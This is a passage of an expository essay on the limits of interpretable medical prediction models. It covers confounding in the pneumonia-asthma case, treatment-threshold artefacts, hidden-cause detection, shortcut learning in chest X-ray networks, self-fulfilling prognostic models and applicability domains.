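| Asthma term in the model | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Deaths among the same asthmatics without intensive care | 30% | 10% |
| Asthma term that an admission decision needs | +1.1 | 0 |

The model is the same in both worlds, and so is any faithful explanation of it. But the right policy is to admit every asthmatic in one world and to ignore asthma in the other. The fitted term is wrong for admissions in both. An expert may well suspect this, but cannot tell from the curve how wrong the term is or in which way.

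If every asthmatic in the data received intensive care, the data don't show how many would have died without it, and that death rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Mukundan and colleagues set out this problem formally, with asthmatics' fate at home as the hidden quantity. Some fitting methods are biased toward simple models and therefore produce a single answer, but Mukundan and colleagues point out that the observations don't necessarily support it.

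A larger dataset makes the estimates more precise but doesn't supply the missing information. With 1,000 asthmatics and 1,000 other patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for the asthma term would run from about −0.49 to +0.08. With 100,000 of each, it would run from −0.23 to −0.18. An analyst would go from doubting that asthma lowers the risk to being almost certain of it, but would know no more about asthmatics at home.

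Ramos (2026) proves a general version of this in *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*. Suppose the true cause of an outcome is missing from the data but affects variables that are present, and an analyst reads any significant association as causal. As the sample grows, the probability that the analyst declares one of those variables a cause approaches 1. Repeating the study will usually reproduce the mistake, because the association is real.

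Sometimes a decision does not require the exact answer. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether an action is justified at every value the evidence allows. If outside evidence put the death rate of asthmatics at home between 15 and 40 percent, admitting them would be right throughout that range. If the range began at 5 percent, the hospital would need to find out more.

### Five causes of an odd curve

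Some oddities are subtler than a term with the wrong sign, such as the small jumps at 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model's age curve. Caruana and colleagues list five possible causes of such details: overfitting, correlation with other inputs, interaction with other inputs, a link with an unmeasured variable, and a real change in the world, such as retirement or a switch of insurer.

Overfitting means the model has learned chance variation in its training data. To check for it, Caruana and colleagues fitted the model to 100 random resamples of the patients and showed the spread of the curves as error bars. The bars were fairly tight around 67 and wider from 86 upwards, so the jump at 86 is more doubtful than the one at 67. The researchers suggest fitting the model to a fresh sample to see whether the jump at 86 reappears.

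A jump caused by a correlated input should change when a developer adds or removes that input and refits the model. An interaction should show up when the developer adds a pair term or draws separate curves for different groups. In the pneumonia data, Lengerich and colleagues found that risk levels off abruptly at a particular blood concentration of urea, a waste product, and that the pattern is clearer in men than in women. They think doctors may have followed a treatment threshold more strictly for men.

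Developers can run all these checks on the data they have, but testing the last two causes requires outside information. These two causes overlap, because a change of insurer is both a real event and an unmeasured variable. If retirement explained the jump at 67, the jump should occur at a different age in a country with a different pension age. If doctors treated patients over 85 less aggressively, treatment records should show it. An expert can propose such tests after looking at the curve but needs other data to run them.

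### Jumps at treatment thresholds

Treatment thresholds leave a more distinctive trace than most hidden causes. Creatinine, for example, is another waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises steadily from 10 percent at a creatinine level of 2 to 30 percent at a level of 6, and doctors give everyone above 4 a treatment that halves the risk. The observed risk then climbs to 20 percent just below 4 and drops to 10 percent just above it. If some doctors start treatment earlier and others later, the drop is more gradual and the curve shows a rounded hump.

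Lengerich and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2022 as *Death by Round Numbers*, simulated eight combinations of treatment benefit and adherence to a threshold. All the distortions were either jumps or reversals of direction. They then built a test for each, to run on the curves of an additive model. The test for jumps compares two versions of a curve:

T = log-likelihood with the jump − log-likelihood with a straight line in its place

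A large positive T means the patients' outcomes fit the jump better. A second test, for reversals, locates the point where the slope changes sign. It is limited to peaks, because a dip usually marks the healthy range of a measurement, with higher risk on either side.

In the pneumonia data, risk rises sharply when systolic blood pressure falls below 80, and drops when creatinine rises above 5. The drop makes no medical sense as an effect of creatinine, since such levels indicate advanced kidney trouble. Both changes occur at round numbers, which are more likely to come from guidelines than from biology.

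Lengerich and colleagues could not confirm from the pneumonia records that treatment was responsible, so they turned to intensive-care data from a Boston hospital system. These data cover about three decades in three successive releases, the latest of which includes treatments. Risk peaked at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 and then fell, while the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. Risk also started to fall at a blood sodium level of 150, where doctors began giving more water and electrolytes. Patients with sodium above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145.

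Changes over time support the same conclusion. In the oldest release, risk rose steeply with urea between 20 and 35 and jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60. These features faded in later releases, as one would expect if they came from medical habits that doctors gave up, but a jump at age 80 remained.

This is good evidence that treatment leaves visible marks on risk curves, but weaker evidence about any particular mark, because a match between a dip in risk and a rise in treatment does not prove that the treatment caused the dip. For example, very high creatinine is also common among people on long-term dialysis, who may be less acutely ill than people whose kidneys have just failed. Lengerich and colleagues say that firm causal conclusions would require prospective studies, which follow patients from the start, and that some jumps may reflect sparse data. The second caution matters because boosted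 trees produced a false jump in the blood-pressure simulation by Chang and colleagues.

### What the expert needs besides the curve

To narrow down the causes of an odd term, an expert has to know how the dataset was created. Such details can matter a lot, as they do in the pneumonia data.

In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) learned rules from data on hospital inpatients only. One rule set marked 35 percent of the test patients as low risk, and only 1 percent of those patients died, which was the standard the project's clinicians had set. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that any model from these data relies on the assumption that low-risk patients would do as well at home, and they planned to check this on a group that included outpatients. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired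 pneumonia* (1997) gives an example of such a check. Its rule came from the same 14,199 inpatients, and its validation included a separate group of 2,287 inpatients and outpatients. Even this kind of check leaves some doubt if doctors chose who went home.

The timing of the measurements also matters. Cooper and colleagues used the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so a low blood pressure in the data may date from the second day, after treatment had begun. A doctor in the emergency department has only the first readings. The curve for blood pressure does not show when the readings were taken.

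The database also stored a zero for both normal values and values missing from the chart. Caruana and colleagues noticed that patients with a zero for urea had a low risk and inferred that doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy. That may be so, but many of those patients may have had a normal result. The same rule applied to past illnesses, so "no asthma" covers both people without asthma and people whose charts did not mention it. If the sickest patients were the least able to give a history, this alone would make asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain look somewhat protective. Better care could explain these patterns without this artefact, as the published explanations propose, but the curves do not rule the artefact out.

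The outcome also needs a definition. Cooper and colleagues counted patients as survivors if they left the hospital alive, including by transfer to another hospital, so a patient who transferred and died the next day counts as a survivor. A condition that often leads to transfers would therefore look safer than it is.

### Confounders that surprise nobody

So far, each problem has announced itself through a term that looked wrong. A confounder that pushes a term further in the direction everyone expects gives no such warning, as with the university that predicted performance from test scores. Mukundan and colleagues use the standard formula for the size of this error. Suppose that an outcome depends on a recorded input x₁ with weight β₁ and on an unrecorded one x₂ with weight β₂. A linear model that has only x₁ gives it the weight

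b₁ = β₁ + β₂ · Cov(x₁, x₂) / Var(x₁)

Suppose a severity score depends on urea level and frailty, but nobody recorded frailty. Both variables have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and their true weights in the score are 0.3 and 0.4. The model gives urea a weight of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is two thirds too high, but the plotted line for urea still rises, as a physician might expect.

The same formula can hide an effect. If the correlation were −0.75, the two parts would cancel and urea would get a weight of zero. An expert might wonder why urea does not matter, but would be much more likely to overlook a flat line than one that slopes the wrong way. The expert's surprise is therefore a poor measure of how much confounding a model contains, because it depends on the direction of the error and on what the expert already believes.

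Analysts sometimes calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away. For stable asthma, the sepsis study estimated that it would have to roughly double the rate of death. This helps if an expert can say whether any such factor is plausible. Ramos objects that these calculations still assume no hidden cause accounts for the entire association, even though that possibility is the one at issue.

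### Searching for hidden common causes

Hidden common causes can sometimes be found without waiting for a surprising result. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) uses causal graphs with a special mark for them. Z → Ŷ means a feature Z is a cause of the model's output Ŷ. Z ↔ Ŷ means Z and Ŷ share an unrecorded cause and Z does not affect Ŷ. A circle at the tail of an arrow, Z ∘→ Ŷ, means the data are not enough to tell whether Z causes Ŷ, the two share an unrecorded cause, or both.

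The FCI algorithm draws the graph. It starts with a line between every pair of variables, removes the line wherever a statistical test finds the two independent (possibly after holding other variables fixed), and works out the arrowheads from the pattern that remains. In one experiment, Sani and colleagues generated images of bars, circles and triangles and built a classifier whose output depended only on the vertical and horizontal bars. They left the horizontal bars out of the list of features. Triangles often appeared with horizontal bars, so the triangles predicted the output without affecting it.

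FCI correctly drew triangle ↔ output. It could do so because circles made triangles more likely but were unrelated to the output. If triangles affected the output, circles would have been related to it too, through the triangles. An output cannot change what is in the image, so a hidden common cause was the only explanation left for the relationship between triangles and the output. The two-worlds example has no such third variable, so its data cannot be used to determine which world is the real one.

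Sani and colleagues also applied the method to a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 239 images and seven findings from radiologists' reports. The method consistently identified three findings, including fluid around the lungs, as possible causes of the network's output. With so few images, this is more a demonstration than an audit. It also addresses only which visible features drive the network's output, not what causes the disease.

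FCI assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only if the graph has no line between them. The transplant model, in which success depends on whether two tissue types match, breaks this assumption because neither type alone is related to the outcome. More importantly for the pneumonia study, FCI does not detect missing mediators. If asthma leads to intensive care and intensive care leads to survival, a graph without intensive care correctly shows an arrow from asthma to survival, but it does not show that the effect depends on treatment.

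Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, start from the people who make the decisions. They estimated the effect of mechanical ventilation on patients who received it, which is

E[Y₁ − Y₀ | ventilated]

where Y₁ is death or survival with ventilation and Y₀ is the same without it. In three intensive-care databases, after adjustment for the recorded signs of illness, ventilation appeared to raise mortality substantially. Physicians would reject this, since they ventilate patients who cannot breathe well enough without help. The likelier explanation is that ventilated patients were sicker in ways that the databases do not record.

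Any such confounder must have influenced the physician's decision, so the physician presumably had access to it. But a physician can't be expected to list every unrecorded cause of ventilation and death. Plečko and colleagues propose showing the physician two patients with similar records, one ventilated and one not, and asking why the treatment differed. Because the records are similar, the answer should point to something unrecorded. They prove that the ventilated patient will tend to be worse off on the hidden factors, provided that each factor makes ventilation more likely and that the factors tend to occur together.

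A more extreme version pairs a ventilated patient with an unventilated one who looks sicker on every recorded measure. In simulations, this did better than close matching when recorded and hidden severity were only loosely related, but when they were strongly related, it did worse for pairs that were far apart.

In the trial on real data, Plečko and colleagues trained a language model to predict ventilation from patients' measurements and clinical notes, and selected 2,000 matched pairs of patients, one ventilated and one not. For each condition that appeared only in the ventilated patient's notes, they deleted every mention and checked whether the predicted chance of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point. The trial used no physicians, and the researchers judged 17 of the 20 conditions that turned up most often to be clinically plausible confounders, including pneumonia, shortness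 of breath and fluid around the lungs.

Adding these conditions to the analysis barely changed the result, and ventilation still appeared to increase the risk of death. Plečko and colleagues suspect that the notes are too incomplete, since even an important condition appears in only a minority of patients' notes. The design produces candidate confounders, but it cannot establish that any of them is a confounder or that the list is complete. It also requires a record of who received the treatment. The 46 inputs of the pneumonia study do not record who received intensive care, so nobody could have used them to form the pairs.

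## Non-causal behaviour and when it matters

A pneumonia model that scores asthma as protective can be right for forecasting deaths but wrong for guiding treatment. An insurer forecasting how many of its members will die of pneumonia next year, without changing their care, should expect fewer deaths among asthmatics because they die less often under the care they now get. But a doctor who uses the same score to decide whom to admit may deny asthmatics the care that keeps their death rate low. In his 2022 slides, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the original model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it.

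A claim that a model behaves non-causally is incomplete until someone names the intervention. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* uses the standard notation, in which P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome among people who happen to have the value x, such as high blood pressure among patients who take a drug. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability if someone sets the value, for instance by giving patients the drug. Nobody can assign asthma to a patient, so the intervention in the admission decision is on care. The insurer needs P(death | asthma), and the doctor needs P(death | asthma, do(send home)). In the earlier example where asthma is dangerous, these were 10 and 30 percent respectively.

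*When Everyone Can Build a Model* points out that a pure forecast may use any association with the outcome, causal or not, as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Deleting asthma from the insurer's model would therefore only make the forecast worse. But that condition no longer holds if the insurer takes the low score as a reason to stop paying for asthmatics' intensive care. The insurer has then intervened too, and its forecast will fail just as the doctor's does.

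### Proxies, shortcuts, leaks and traces of care

Different non-causal inputs fail under different conditions, so it helps to know which kind a model relies on. Some are harmless proxies. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a teacher who estimates from students' grades how many hours they studied. Studying raises grades, but giving a student extra points adds no study time. The estimate still works for a teacher who only wants to know the hours, though it would go wrong if the teacher began to mark more generously.

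A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't meaningfully related to the task. Radiographers place a small metal token in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right, and hospitals use different tokens. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found that a network could use the token to recognise the hospital. If one hospital has many more pneumonia patients, the token also predicts pneumonia.

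Leakage means that the outcome has got into an input. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examines networks whose images of infected patients came largely from figures in scientific publications. Some of these images had arrows and other annotations, which the networks used. Whoever drew the arrows presumably already knew the diagnosis, whereas a new patient's X-ray will have no arrows for the networks to use.

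Traces of past care are harder to spot as confounders because they are genuine medical findings. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. In an emergency department, it could then miss the patients who have not yet been treated and most need help. Testing at other hospitals may not expose the fault, since hospitals everywhere use these tubes. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) still describes the tube as a typical shortcut.

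### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. In the Mount Sinai set, 34.2 percent of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent in the other two. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

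The pooled score of 0.931 was misleading. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The pooled score was higher than both because much of it came from telling the two hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861. Another network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9 percent of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Covering the metal token would not have stopped it, because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. In a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to do so with at least 95 percent certainty.

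To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues put together training sets that differed only in those rates:

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The imbalance improved the test score and made the model worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, and performance fell significantly in three of the five comparisons with natural pneumonia rates. But the experiment is good evidence that networks use a hospital's identity when doing so improves their predictions.

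The problem can also arise within one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told their images apart in all 6,254 test cases. The emergency department's system stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers discovered this only when they inspected the images by hand.

DeGrave and colleagues (2021) examined a more extreme case. Developers of COVID-19 detectors had taken positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues recreated such a dataset from 408 images in a public COVID-19 collection and 112,120 older NIH images. Their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Simpler models did no better, and networks trained on the Spanish images also lost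 performance when tested on the recreated dataset.

They then edited images to see what the networks relied on. In one pair, they swapped the left-or-right markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. The uninfected patient's score rose by 13.85 in log-odds, which multiplies the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. However, some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from either source. If the infection were more common in men everywhere, a network could use sex instead of signs of disease and still pass a test at another hospital.

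DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of these detectors was probably rare or nonexistent. In the same article, Janizek said that a system might seem to behave well on a few X-rays, with problems becoming clear only across many. This is a practical reason to describe the whole model, since a doctor who checks one explanation at a time may never see the pattern.

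Researchers have since found more shortcuts and tried to remove them, with partial success. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes evidence that networks also exploit cues that are not obvious to people, which makes it hard for an expert to object to them. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that retraining reduced the performance gaps between patient groups, but that the gaps reappeared at other hospitals. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a model trained on both real and artificially edited X-rays. This training largely stopped the model from using shortcuts, but it still predicted pneumonia too often when the editing had added a lung mass, and it tended to miss one disease when another was present.

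Removing a signal also does harm if the signal carries real information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites a study of tissue images in which Zhang suppressed the hospital signal in a network's internal features. The AUC for guessing the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. But hospitals differ in how ill their patients are as well as in their equipment, so suppressing the hospital signal can discard legitimate information. According to the review, a network may also encode the hospital without using it for the diagnosis. Generalisation across institutions remains difficult, according to *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026).

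### What an input does to the output and what it does in the world

A curve that rises with blood pressure shows that the model predicts a higher risk for higher values. It does not by itself show that raising a patient's blood pressure would raise their risk. Zhao and Hastie work out when one curve can support both claims.

They start from a coincidence. Judea Pearl's back-door formula for the causal effect of an input X on an outcome Y, with C for the other inputs, is

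E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_c E[Y | X = x, C = c] · P(C = c)

This is an average over everyone's values of the other inputs, with X set to x. Partial dependence takes the same average of the model's outputs. If those outputs are close to the true expected outcomes, the curve shows the causal effect of X, provided that the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion:

1. None of the other inputs is an effect of X, even an indirect one.
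2. The other inputs block every back-door path, meaning every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

Including a common cause of two variables in the model blocks the path that runs through it, while including a common effect opens the path through it. Asthma fails the criterion if having a regular doctor affects both diagnosis and survival but is missing from the data, because the path through it then stays open. Adding intensive care to the inputs would not block that path, and it would break the rule against including effects of asthma.

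Zhao and Hastie try the method on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They fit three kinds of black box and plot partial dependence on the concentration of nitrogen oxides, a measure of air pollution. Prices seem insensitive to pollution up to about 0.67 parts per ten million and then drop. To read this as the effect of pollution, they assume that pollution does not influence any other input and that those inputs block all back-door paths. They leave open whether the drop is causal. Someone who knows Boston might question the first assumption, because the data include the share of poorer residents, which is partly an effect of pollution if dirty air drives wealthier families away.

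Adding inputs can therefore make a curve less causal while making the model more accurate. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* demonstrates this with simulated data on a drug that lowers blood pressure. With the right inputs, the fitted model recovered the drug's effect. Adding an input influenced by hidden causes of dose and of blood pressure gave the best fit, so an analyst choosing inputs by accuracy would have selected that model, but it wrongly predicted that a higher dose would raise blood pressure.

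Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, study how inputs affect the model's output instead of the real outcome. They prove that partial dependence shows an input's natural direct effect on the output, which is how the prediction changes when someone sets that input and all the others keep their observed values. This holds whether or not the model is accurate, because its output depends only on its inputs.

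Their example has parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S. Apart from random variation,

F = 2P³ and S = F − P²

If parental income P rises from 0 to 1, funding rises by 2 and salary changes by 2 − 1 = +1. With funding held fixed, salary changes by −1. The total and direct effects have opposite signs, and partial dependence covers only the direct effect. Partial dependence can also get the direct effect wrong. When Loftus and colleagues fitted a random forest to data from these equations, the plot correctly showed that the forest's predicted salary rose with parental income at fixed funding, but the true salary falls.

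The causal dependence plots of Loftus and colleagues let the reader choose which effect to see. The reader supplies a causal model of how the inputs affect one another, and the computer uses it to update the other inputs when one changes. If a pneumonia model included intensive care as an input, a total dependence plot would let asthma change whether a patient gets intensive care, whereas a partial dependence plot would hold that fixed. The result depends on the causal model, so Loftus and colleagues suggest showing the range of curves under competing causal models.

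### Can a good model and a true explanation reveal how the world works?

An expert who has a very accurate model and a faithful explanation of it might hope to dispense with causal assumptions. Oh and Jin argue that this is impossible if the aim is to learn about the world's causes or mechanisms:

1. Reliability is a match between the model's predictions and real outcomes.
2. Faithfulness is a match between the explanation and the model.
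3. Neither match depends on how the world produces the outcomes.
4. Two models can agree with the world on every input and still compute their predictions in different ways.
5. Both models are then perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation, even if only one of them works as the world does.
6. Reliability and faithfulness therefore cannot justify the belief that the world works as the explanation describes.

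Suppose a child builds a staircase from blocks, with one block in the first column, two in the next and so on up to n. One program predicts the number of blocks by adding up the columns, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both are always right. A faithful explanation of the second program would describe a multiplication and a halving, which the child never did. Someone who studied the first program would form a true belief about the child, but only by luck, because the second program predicts just as accurately.

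Oh and Jin consider several replies. The philosopher Juan Durán holds that a good record of reliability can justify believing a model's results without an account of why they are right. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions, which are all the insurer needs, but not for claims about mechanisms. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a model can be useful without resembling what it models. Like the idealised models of physics, it can show how a real phenomenon might work, provided that something links the two. Oh and Jin agree, but point out that the link has to come from outside the model, such as from established theory or an experiment. They think that even a hypothesis needs such support, because a faithful description of the model does not separate signs of disease from quirks of the training data.

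A developer could also build in causal knowledge by allowing only models with the right causal structure. Oh and Jin grant that a faithful explanation would then describe that structure correctly. But this would not be a discovery, because the developer put the structure there.

The argument seems sound, though its conclusion is modest. It shows that a mechanism can't be inferred from reliability and faithfulness alone. As Oh and Jin say, scientists don't usually publish a claim about a mechanism on that basis, but also consult earlier research and run experiments.

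Experts can often validate a model without learning the causal mechanism behind what it predicts, such as how the COVID-19 virus damages lungs. If an explanation shows that one of the COVID-19 networks relies on the left-or-right marker, a radiographer can add that markers vary between hospitals. Together, these facts give good reason to expect the network to fail at a hospital with different markers.

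The same approach can guide a test when ordinary data cannot settle the question. Oh and Jin suggest two ways to tell apart their two lung-disease models, one of which relies on posture: find a ward that positions every patient the same way, or edit an image to add disease without changing the posture. Both require someone who knows which features reflect disease and which reflect posture. It is harder to show that a model is sound this way than to find a fault in it, because even if an expert recognises every input as medically sensible, the model's use of those inputs may not hold under an intervention.

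### Harm from accurate predictions

A model can rely on a real cause of death, predict accurately and still harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

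To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, which radiotherapy does not affect:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only slow tumours (with the model) | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

One patient in ten dies who would otherwise have lived, yet the model's AUC rises because the hospital has made the patients with the worst outlook do even worse, so the two groups are easier to tell apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. In simulations, they found that it does not require extreme treatment effects or a large difference in treatment effect between the groups. The policy is plausible, since doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid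 overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

A model's AUC can also fall when its use helps patients. Suppose the hospital had given nobody radiotherapy and then used the model to offer it to patients with fast-growing tumours. Their survival would rise from 20 to 40 percent, and the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would keep the harmful policy and drop this one.

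Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, gives a different signal. In the harmful case, the model predicts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20 percent survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before its introduction stays calibrated afterwards only if, for every group of patients, either the treatment has not changed or the change makes no difference to outcomes. A model that stays perfectly calibrated has therefore not improved the treatment decisions it was meant to improve.

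A global explanation would have given an oncologist little cause for alarm, because it would show survival falling as tumours grow faster, which is true and expected. To foresee the harm, the oncologist would need to know three things that the explanation doesn't show: everyone in the training data had received radiotherapy, the hospital planned to withhold it from patients with low scores, and fast-growing tumours respond well to it.

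Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case, with one yes-or-no input, a fixed threshold and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. They argue more generally that the best evidence that a model is safe to act on comes from a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares how the two groups' patients fare.

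## Limits of applicability

A trial shows whether a model helps the patients of the caregivers who took part. The model may be beyond its limits of applicability at another hospital that has different patients, treats them differently, or uses the model's score for another purpose.

Some inputs x are unfamiliar, meaning that their frequency p(x) in the training records is close to zero. The pneumonia data contain only adults, so a child's inputs would be unfamiliar. In some settings, the probability p(y | x) of outcome y given inputs x differs from that in the training data. An asthmatic at a hospital that gives asthmatics no special care may have the same inputs as one in the training data but a higher risk. The label y is unsuitable for some uses because the user cares about a different outcome.

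A second model by Caruana and colleagues shows how a label can mislead. They fitted it to the records of 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. In their pneumonia model, being 86 adds about 0.35 to the log-odds of death, but in the readmission model, being 90 or older adds only 0.03 to the log-odds of return. The effect is small partly because hospitals try not to discharge patients who are likely to come back, and because thousands of more specific inputs carry most of the information. But some very old patients die at home and are labelled as not readmitted. A manager who took a low readmission score as a sign of good health would be wrong about those patients and could not tell this from the age curve alone.

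### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemical regulators made such limits part of model validation more than twenty years ago. They use models that predict a substance's properties, such as its toxicity, from its molecular structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five things such a model should have: a defined endpoint, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of fit and predictive performance, and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation. According to the notes to the principles, the domain needs defining because these models simplify and are therefore reliable only for certain types of structure, physical and chemical properties, and mechanisms of action. The endpoint, which is the property the model predicts, needs defining because different experiments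 can measure the same property in different ways, an instance of the label problem.

Experience with the principles showed that a valid model can still produce unacceptable predictions. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds a check of each prediction. An assessor asks whether the input was correct, whether the substance lies within the model's domain, whether the prediction is reliable, and whether the result suits the regulatory purpose. If the substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction. The assessor must also reassess an approved model for each new purpose.

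The framework also warns about models that work from a list of molecular fragments with known harmful effects. If a substance contains none of the listed fragments, the model predicts no effect, but this may only mean that the developers had no data on the fragments it does contain. Because a narrower domain generally gives a better test score, an accuracy figure means little unless the developers state the domain in which they measured it.

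The OECD does not prescribe a way to compute the domain. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for chemists, offers eleven methods. The simplest records the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and accepts any case whose inputs all fall within those ranges. It also accepts combinations that never occur, such as the pregnant 85-year-old from the partial dependence example, because each value is within range on its own.

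Other methods measure the distance from the new case to its nearest neighbours in the training data, or to the centre of the data, and reject cases beyond a cutoff. Density methods place a small bump K over each of the n training cases and add up the bumps at the new case x:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)

A low value means that few training cases lie nearby. It identifies cases such as a pregnant 85-year-old, and those that fall in a gap in the middle of the data, which ranges miss.

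Someone still has to choose the cutoff, and there is no universal ground truth about what lies inside a model's domain, as *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) notes. That paper uses a strict density cutoff to keep only the most reliable predictions. Another solution is to tie the cutoff to measured performance. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) describes how makers of environmental maps do this. They measure how dissimilar the test cases were from the training cases during cross-validation, and trust the map only where conditions are no more dissimilar than that. In the paper's example, the cross-validated accuracy came closer to the map's true accuracy once the researchers excluded areas beyond that limit.

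Methods for judging whether inputs belong inside a model's domain work fairly well. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) reports a test of a density method on models of 33 material properties. The method was right about whether test data belonged inside the domain more than 80 percent of the time for 30 of the properties when the domain was defined by the accuracy of the predictions, and for 25 when it was defined by the accuracy of the models' error bars.

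But all of these methods use only the inputs, x. If a new hospital's patients resemble the training patients on every recorded input but get different treatment, none of the methods will flag them, even though the relation between inputs and outcome has changed.

### Where the data stop

A fitted function returns a number for any input. An additive model will produce a risk of death for a patient aged 300, and its formula does not show that the oldest patient in the training data was 106.

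A model's predictions beyond the range of its training data depend on the fitting method. Suppose risk rises by 0.03 log-odds for each year of age up to 90, and the training data contain nobody older. A tree model splits patients at thresholds within the data, so everyone above the highest threshold gets the same score, and the curve is flat from 90 onwards. A linear model's curve keeps rising, and by age 105 it has added 15 × 0.03 = 0.45 log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.57. If both models put the risk at 30 percent at age 90, the tree model gives a 105-year-old 30 percent and the linear model about 40 percent. Both models fit the existing patients equally well, and a faithful explanation would describe each correctly, but the training data contain no patients of that age to support either prediction.

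The real pneumonia model has a similar problem at high ages. Its age curve rises steeply from 66, levels off at around 90 and drops after 100. Taken literally, the drop means that a patient of 103 is safer than one of 95. Caruana and colleagues think the drop is probably not real, because the data contain very few patients of 95 or older and the error bars between 90 and 106 are wide enough to be consistent with a constant risk. They also mention the possibility that people who live past 100 are unusually robust.

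The levelling off is harder to judge. Treatment may work equally well at all ages above 85, people that old may be dying of other illnesses, or risk may keep rising without the model having learned it. Trees also produce flat stretches wherever there are too few patients to justify another split, so an expert cannot tell from the shape of the curve which explanation is right.

The curve for heart rate shows high risk at very low rates (10 to 30 beats a minute) and very high ones (125 to 200), and little change between 40 and 120. When Caruana and colleagues looked into the curve's unusual shape, they found that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. For 91 percent of patients the recorded value was 0, the database's code for both normal and missing values. A physician who didn't know this might find the flat section reassuring, since most healthy people have heart rates in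 that range. The researchers were not sure what the model should predict in that range.

This would matter at a hospital that records every patient's actual pulse. It would enter 80 for a patient who would have been coded as 0 in the training data, and the model would score most of the hospital's patients using the part of the curve that isn't based on any data. Recoding normal rates as 0 would fix the problem, but only someone who knew about the coding would think to do it.

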